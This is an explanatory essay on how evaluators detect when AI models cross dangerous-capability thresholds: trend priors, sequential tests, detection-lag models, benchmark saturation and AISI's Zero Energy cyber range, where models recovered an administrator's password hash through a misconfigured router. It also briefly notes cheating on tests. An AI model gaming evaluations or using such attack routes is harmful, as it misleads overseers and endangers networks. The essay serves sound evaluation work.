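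An adaptive test lets evaluators follow up a suspicious result immediately and leaves them fewer transcripts to read. They can keep much of that benefit while requiring a minimum number of runs, choosing some tasks at random from the whole bank, and having someone review the evidence before the test stops. In the SecProbe trial of security repair, adding 28 random spot checks to the 140 adaptively chosen tasks would reduce the saving in tasks over random selection from 23% to 7%. The smaller saving is reasonable for a test whose main purpose is to avoid missing a dangerous model.

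## Following the threshold across successive models

An evaluator has usually tested a model's predecessor, so she can begin with a prior based on that result instead of treating every level of ability as equally likely. Sometimes she has to rely mostly on that prior. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but too few of the tasks were hard enough to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices on an open-ended research task, as well as on the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

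### When the trend helps and when it misleads

Suppose time horizons double every four months, the last model had a horizon of 4 hours, and a new model arrives four months after it. The trend predicts a horizon of 8 hours, which is 3 doublings above one hour. The evaluator thinks this prediction has a standard deviation of one doubling. The pass mark is 32 hours, or 5 doublings above one hour. She also runs a short test, whose estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings.

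To combine the two, she weights each by one over its variance, which is 1 for the trend and 0.44 for the test:

combined estimate = (1 × 3 + 0.44 × test estimate) / 1.44

The result has a standard deviation of 0.83 doublings. She would need more than three times as many runs to get that precision from the test alone. If the test also gives an estimate of 8 hours, adding the trend lowers the probability that the model is above the pass mark from 9% to 0.8%.

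Suppose the model has jumped ahead of the trend and the test suggests 64 hours. The combined estimate is 3.92 doublings, or 15 hours. Based on the test alone, the probability that the model is above the pass mark would be 75%, but including the trend lowers it to 9.8%. Under the earlier assumptions, safeguards are called for when this probability exceeds 10%, so she would declare the model below the threshold even though it had scored twice the pass mark.

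She can reduce this danger by allowing for a break in the trend. The last row of the table gives a 10% chance that the trend has broken, in which case the prediction has a standard deviation of three doublings.

| Evidence | Probability of being above if the test suggests 8 hours | Probability of being above if the test suggests 64 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 9% | 75% |
| Test and trend | 0.8% | 9.8% |
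| Test and trend, with a 10% chance of a break | 1.1% | 17% |

Allowing for a break adds almost no testing when the trend holds. After a jump, it keeps the probability high enough to require safeguards, though 17% is still far below what the test alone would suggest. A more cautious evaluator can use the trend only to choose her first tasks and base the verdict on Wald's ratio, which doesn't use a prior. She then saves less testing, but an outdated trend can't lead her to dismiss a surprising result.

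New models have already broken from estimated trends in cyber capability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Leaving out any one model had moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate therefore didn't depend heavily on any single model, but this check couldn't show whether the next model would follow the trend.

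Software trends have also become steeper. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from METR's November update. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A doubling time of 8 months predicts growth by a factor of 1.7 over six months, while one of 3.6 months predicts a factor of 3.2.

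A trend in one field is also an unreliable prior for another. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. It warns that capabilities in other areas may not have accelerated as much. An evaluator testing for biological risks should therefore give a software trend little weight.

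### A model of late detection

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models what happens when evaluators test a series of increasingly dangerous AI systems. The paper puts danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. Tests for levels the system hasn't reached never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

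How often the tests miss something depends on their sensitivity, r, which can differ along the scale. If r is constant between the threshold and the system's true level, the chance of missing the crossing is

e^(−r × (true level − threshold))

Evaluators would miss a system one level above the threshold 14% of the time with a sensitivity of 2, and 61% of the time with a sensitivity of 0.5. If sensitivity varies, they multiply each sensitivity by the width of the range it covers and add up the results.

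Bova and colleagues use the model to study two kinds of failure. Bias is the average gap between the estimate and the true level of danger, and with constant sensitivity it approaches 1/r. Lag is how long systems go on improving after they cross the threshold before a test detects it. In one example, the threshold is 5, and sensitivity is 0.5 up to level 6 but only 0.1 beyond it, because evaluators have built few tests for the worst dangers. Even when systems reach level 10, the chance that no test has detected the crossing is

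e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = 41%.

Raising the sensitivity to 2 below level 6 cuts this to 9%. Putting nearly all the tests above level 6 can also hide a system's approach to the threshold. If sensitivity is 0.1 all the way up to the threshold, a system at level 5 will look on average as though it were at level 1.

Bova and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to split a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers. The next table applies their formula to an invented case in which earlier systems have reached level 4, the threshold is 5, and the budget allows a sensitivity of 2 across two levels or 1 across four.

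| Levels covered by the tests | Chance of missing the crossing, system at level 6 | Chance of missing the crossing, system at level 10 | Average estimate for a system at level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 14% | 14% | 5.5 |
| 8 to 10 | 100% | 2% | 9.4 |
| 4 to 6 and 8 to 10 | 37% | 5% | 8.7 |

Tests near the frontier work well if progress is gradual, but they make a system at level 10 look barely dangerous. The split avoids the worst result in each column, but it more than doubles the chance of missing a small crossing, which is a real drawback for an evaluator with a small budget.

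Later progress has cast doubt on some of the model's assumptions. One is that danger lies on a single scale. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which included tests of single cyber skills, average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but success at evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Another assumption is that tests never give false alarms, but undetected cheating can cause them.

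The assumption that is now the least accurate is that a test costs about the same to build at every level of danger. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over $1 million, excluding the cost of developing the tasks. Tests therefore tend to be least sensitive where danger is highest, as in the example with the 41% chance of missing the crossing.

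Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't work out the sensitivity of real evaluations, so their percentages are only illustrative. Their advice to build hard tests early has held up well, as METR's experience shows.

### Why a search needs failures

The highest danger level detected is a lower bound on what a model can do. To declare a model below a threshold, an evaluator needs an upper bound, which requires tasks that the model fails. Suppose a model solves five different 30-hour tasks. On the earlier success curve, h/(h + t), this would happen 3% of the time if the model's horizon were 30 hours, 62% if it were 300 hours and 95% if it were 3,000 hours. These results are evidence against a short horizon but can't rule out a very long one. Repeating the tasks or using a better rule to choose among them won't help.

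METR ran into this problem soon after enlarging its suite in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of them. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. About three weeks later, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end of that model's interval was 66 hours, more than five times the estimate.

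In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate to about eight or 20 hours. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a policy had set its threshold at 24 hours, METR could no longer have used its suite to determine reliably whether a leading model had crossed it.

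METR's November update eased the shortage. Faisal reports that on the new suite, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The update extended the range well beyond 16 hours, but it came nearly ten months after the previous enlargement, long enough for horizons to grow more than sixfold at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

When the hard tasks run out, evaluators turn to other evidence. According to the METR researcher's post, Claude Opus 4.6 maxed out the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out its next capability level for earlier models. Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and they said no. Their answer is useful evidence, but outsiders have reason to distrust a developer's survey of its own staff.

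An outside assessor with access to a company's internal evidence is more independent, though readers may still be unable to check the reasoning. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

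### The range that was meant to last

A shortage of hard tasks also affects tests of dangerous capabilities. After Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built a series of harder cyber ranges (simulated networks for attack exercises). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps.

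In the task Zorz (2026) describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, a model started with access to the network but no login details for its Windows domains. It had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research domain's main administrator account. Earlier AISI ranges had included a weak path for models to find, but the Zero Energy range had none.

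AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

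AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer.

The range was easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security patches from September 2026 onward. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to alarms. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and the models' own safeguards were off. The results don't show that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company.

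These results are still strong evidence of a large advance. Twelve successes in 12 runs put the success rate on this range at 78% or higher, with 95% confidence. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. But the models attacked the same network in all these runs, so the results are much weaker evidence of success rates on other hardened networks.

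AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models met OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI had concluded this about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier, so Zero Energy confirmed a threshold crossing that was already known.

### What the missing rungs could have shown

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy and the next two models always did, so the results can't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came or how much harder a range the newer models could complete. Testing easier and harder versions could show both. AISI could make easier versions by giving the model a stolen password, removing some of the defences or starting it inside the network, and harder ones by repairing the router, turning the password protection back on, installing current patches and adding active defenders.

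The easier tests should be shorter attacks, because tests of single skills may not separate the models well. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's tests of simulated network attacks. A small gap like that can grow when an attack requires many steps in a row. If an older model succeeds at each step 85% of the time, a newer one succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failed step ends the attack, the older model would complete a ten-step attack about 20% of the time and the newer one about 90%.

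| Steps in the attack | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 99% |
| 5 | 44% | 95% |
| 10 | 20% | 90% |
| 20 | 4% | 82% |

An evaluator who used only the 20-step attack would probably see the older model fail all ten attempts and conclude that it was far from dangerous. If she also ran the 5-step and 10-step attacks, she would see that the model often got part of the way and that a modest gain in reliability could let its successor finish the 20-step attack. That would be a good reason to test the successor early, on harder tasks.

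Real agents can often retry a failed step, so the true curve could look quite different. If GPT-6 Astra succeeded mainly because it could do original research that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't, Sol might have failed the easier rungs too, and the jump would still have been a surprise.

Harder rungs would have been more certain to help. In the earlier example of Wald's test, two successes are enough for a verdict, so an adaptive evaluator would have moved GPT-6.2 Astra to a harder version long before its twelfth run. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which suggests that harder rungs could still have stopped that model.

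### When to test again

An evaluator can estimate how long a verdict of "below" will last from the distance to the pass mark:

months until crossing = doubling time × log₂(pass mark / current horizon)

She should use the upper end of her interval as the current horizon, to allow for measurement error. If the upper end is 16 hours and the pass mark is 64, the model is two doublings away, which would take 16 months at a doubling time of 8 months but only 7.2 months at 3.6. She then has to subtract the time needed to run the next test and prepare safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end was 66 hours, already above the pass mark, so another test would be due immediately. Harder tasks that narrow the interval can therefore also allow a longer gap between tests.

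The formula assumes steady progress, so the evaluator also needs to retest when the model changes, even if the retest date hasn't arrived. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests than the one AISI had tested first. It was the first model to complete a range called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. An evaluator who treated the earlier result as final for Mythos Preview would have missed this improvement.

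Testing each checkpoint on a few of the tasks that the previous one failed is a precaution that takes little compute, but a few runs can easily miss a new ability. A checkpoint that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has only a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two runs, compared with 96% in nine.

When tests are frequent, each can have a higher chance of missing a crossing, because the next test may detect it. Suppose an evaluator tests every four months with a 1% chance of missing a crossing. If models can cross the threshold at any time, she will detect the crossing about two months late on average. Testing every month with a 10% chance of missing a crossing would cut the average delay to about 0.6 months. With a 10% limit on false alarms in Wald's test, she would need 13 straight failures each month instead of 27 every four months, or roughly twice as many runs. The chance of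 at least one false alarm over the four months could rise from 10% to 34%, so she would have to recheck alarms with new tasks.

This works only if the tests miss crossings for independent reasons. If the task bank lacks the dangerous task, every monthly test will miss the crossing. A company deciding whether to release a model can't count on next month's test to catch what this one missed, especially if it is publishing the weights. That decision still needs the stricter limit.

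Models can also change faster than evaluators can build tests. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. OpenAI had rated that model High for cyber, but six weeks later it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. The Zero Energy test took more than three times as long to build.

New tasks therefore have to be well beyond the abilities of the models that exist when work on them begins. For a test that takes five months to build, the table shows how much longer than today's horizon its tasks must be to match the leading models when the test is finished and six months later.

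| Doubling time | To match models when finished | To match models six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.1 times | 5.1 times |
| 3.6 months | 2.6 times | 8.3 times |

If leading models have a horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, the tasks should take a person about 330 hours. Such a task would take one person more than eight working weeks, so just timing the attempt would use up much of the five months. According to Lee, METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt would cost over $16,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make time for it. Evaluators could start building the next set of tasks before models saturate the current one, and use experts' estimates until they have measured times.

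Changing the tasks also makes a threshold harder to follow over time. When METR introduced version 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model was the same. With a three-hour pass mark, GPT-5 would have gone from below it to above it. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because the new version lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for recent ones. METR could see these changes because it had rerun 14 of its 33 models. An evaluator who replaces her tasks should likewise rerun at least the last few models on the new tasks before using their old results as a prior.
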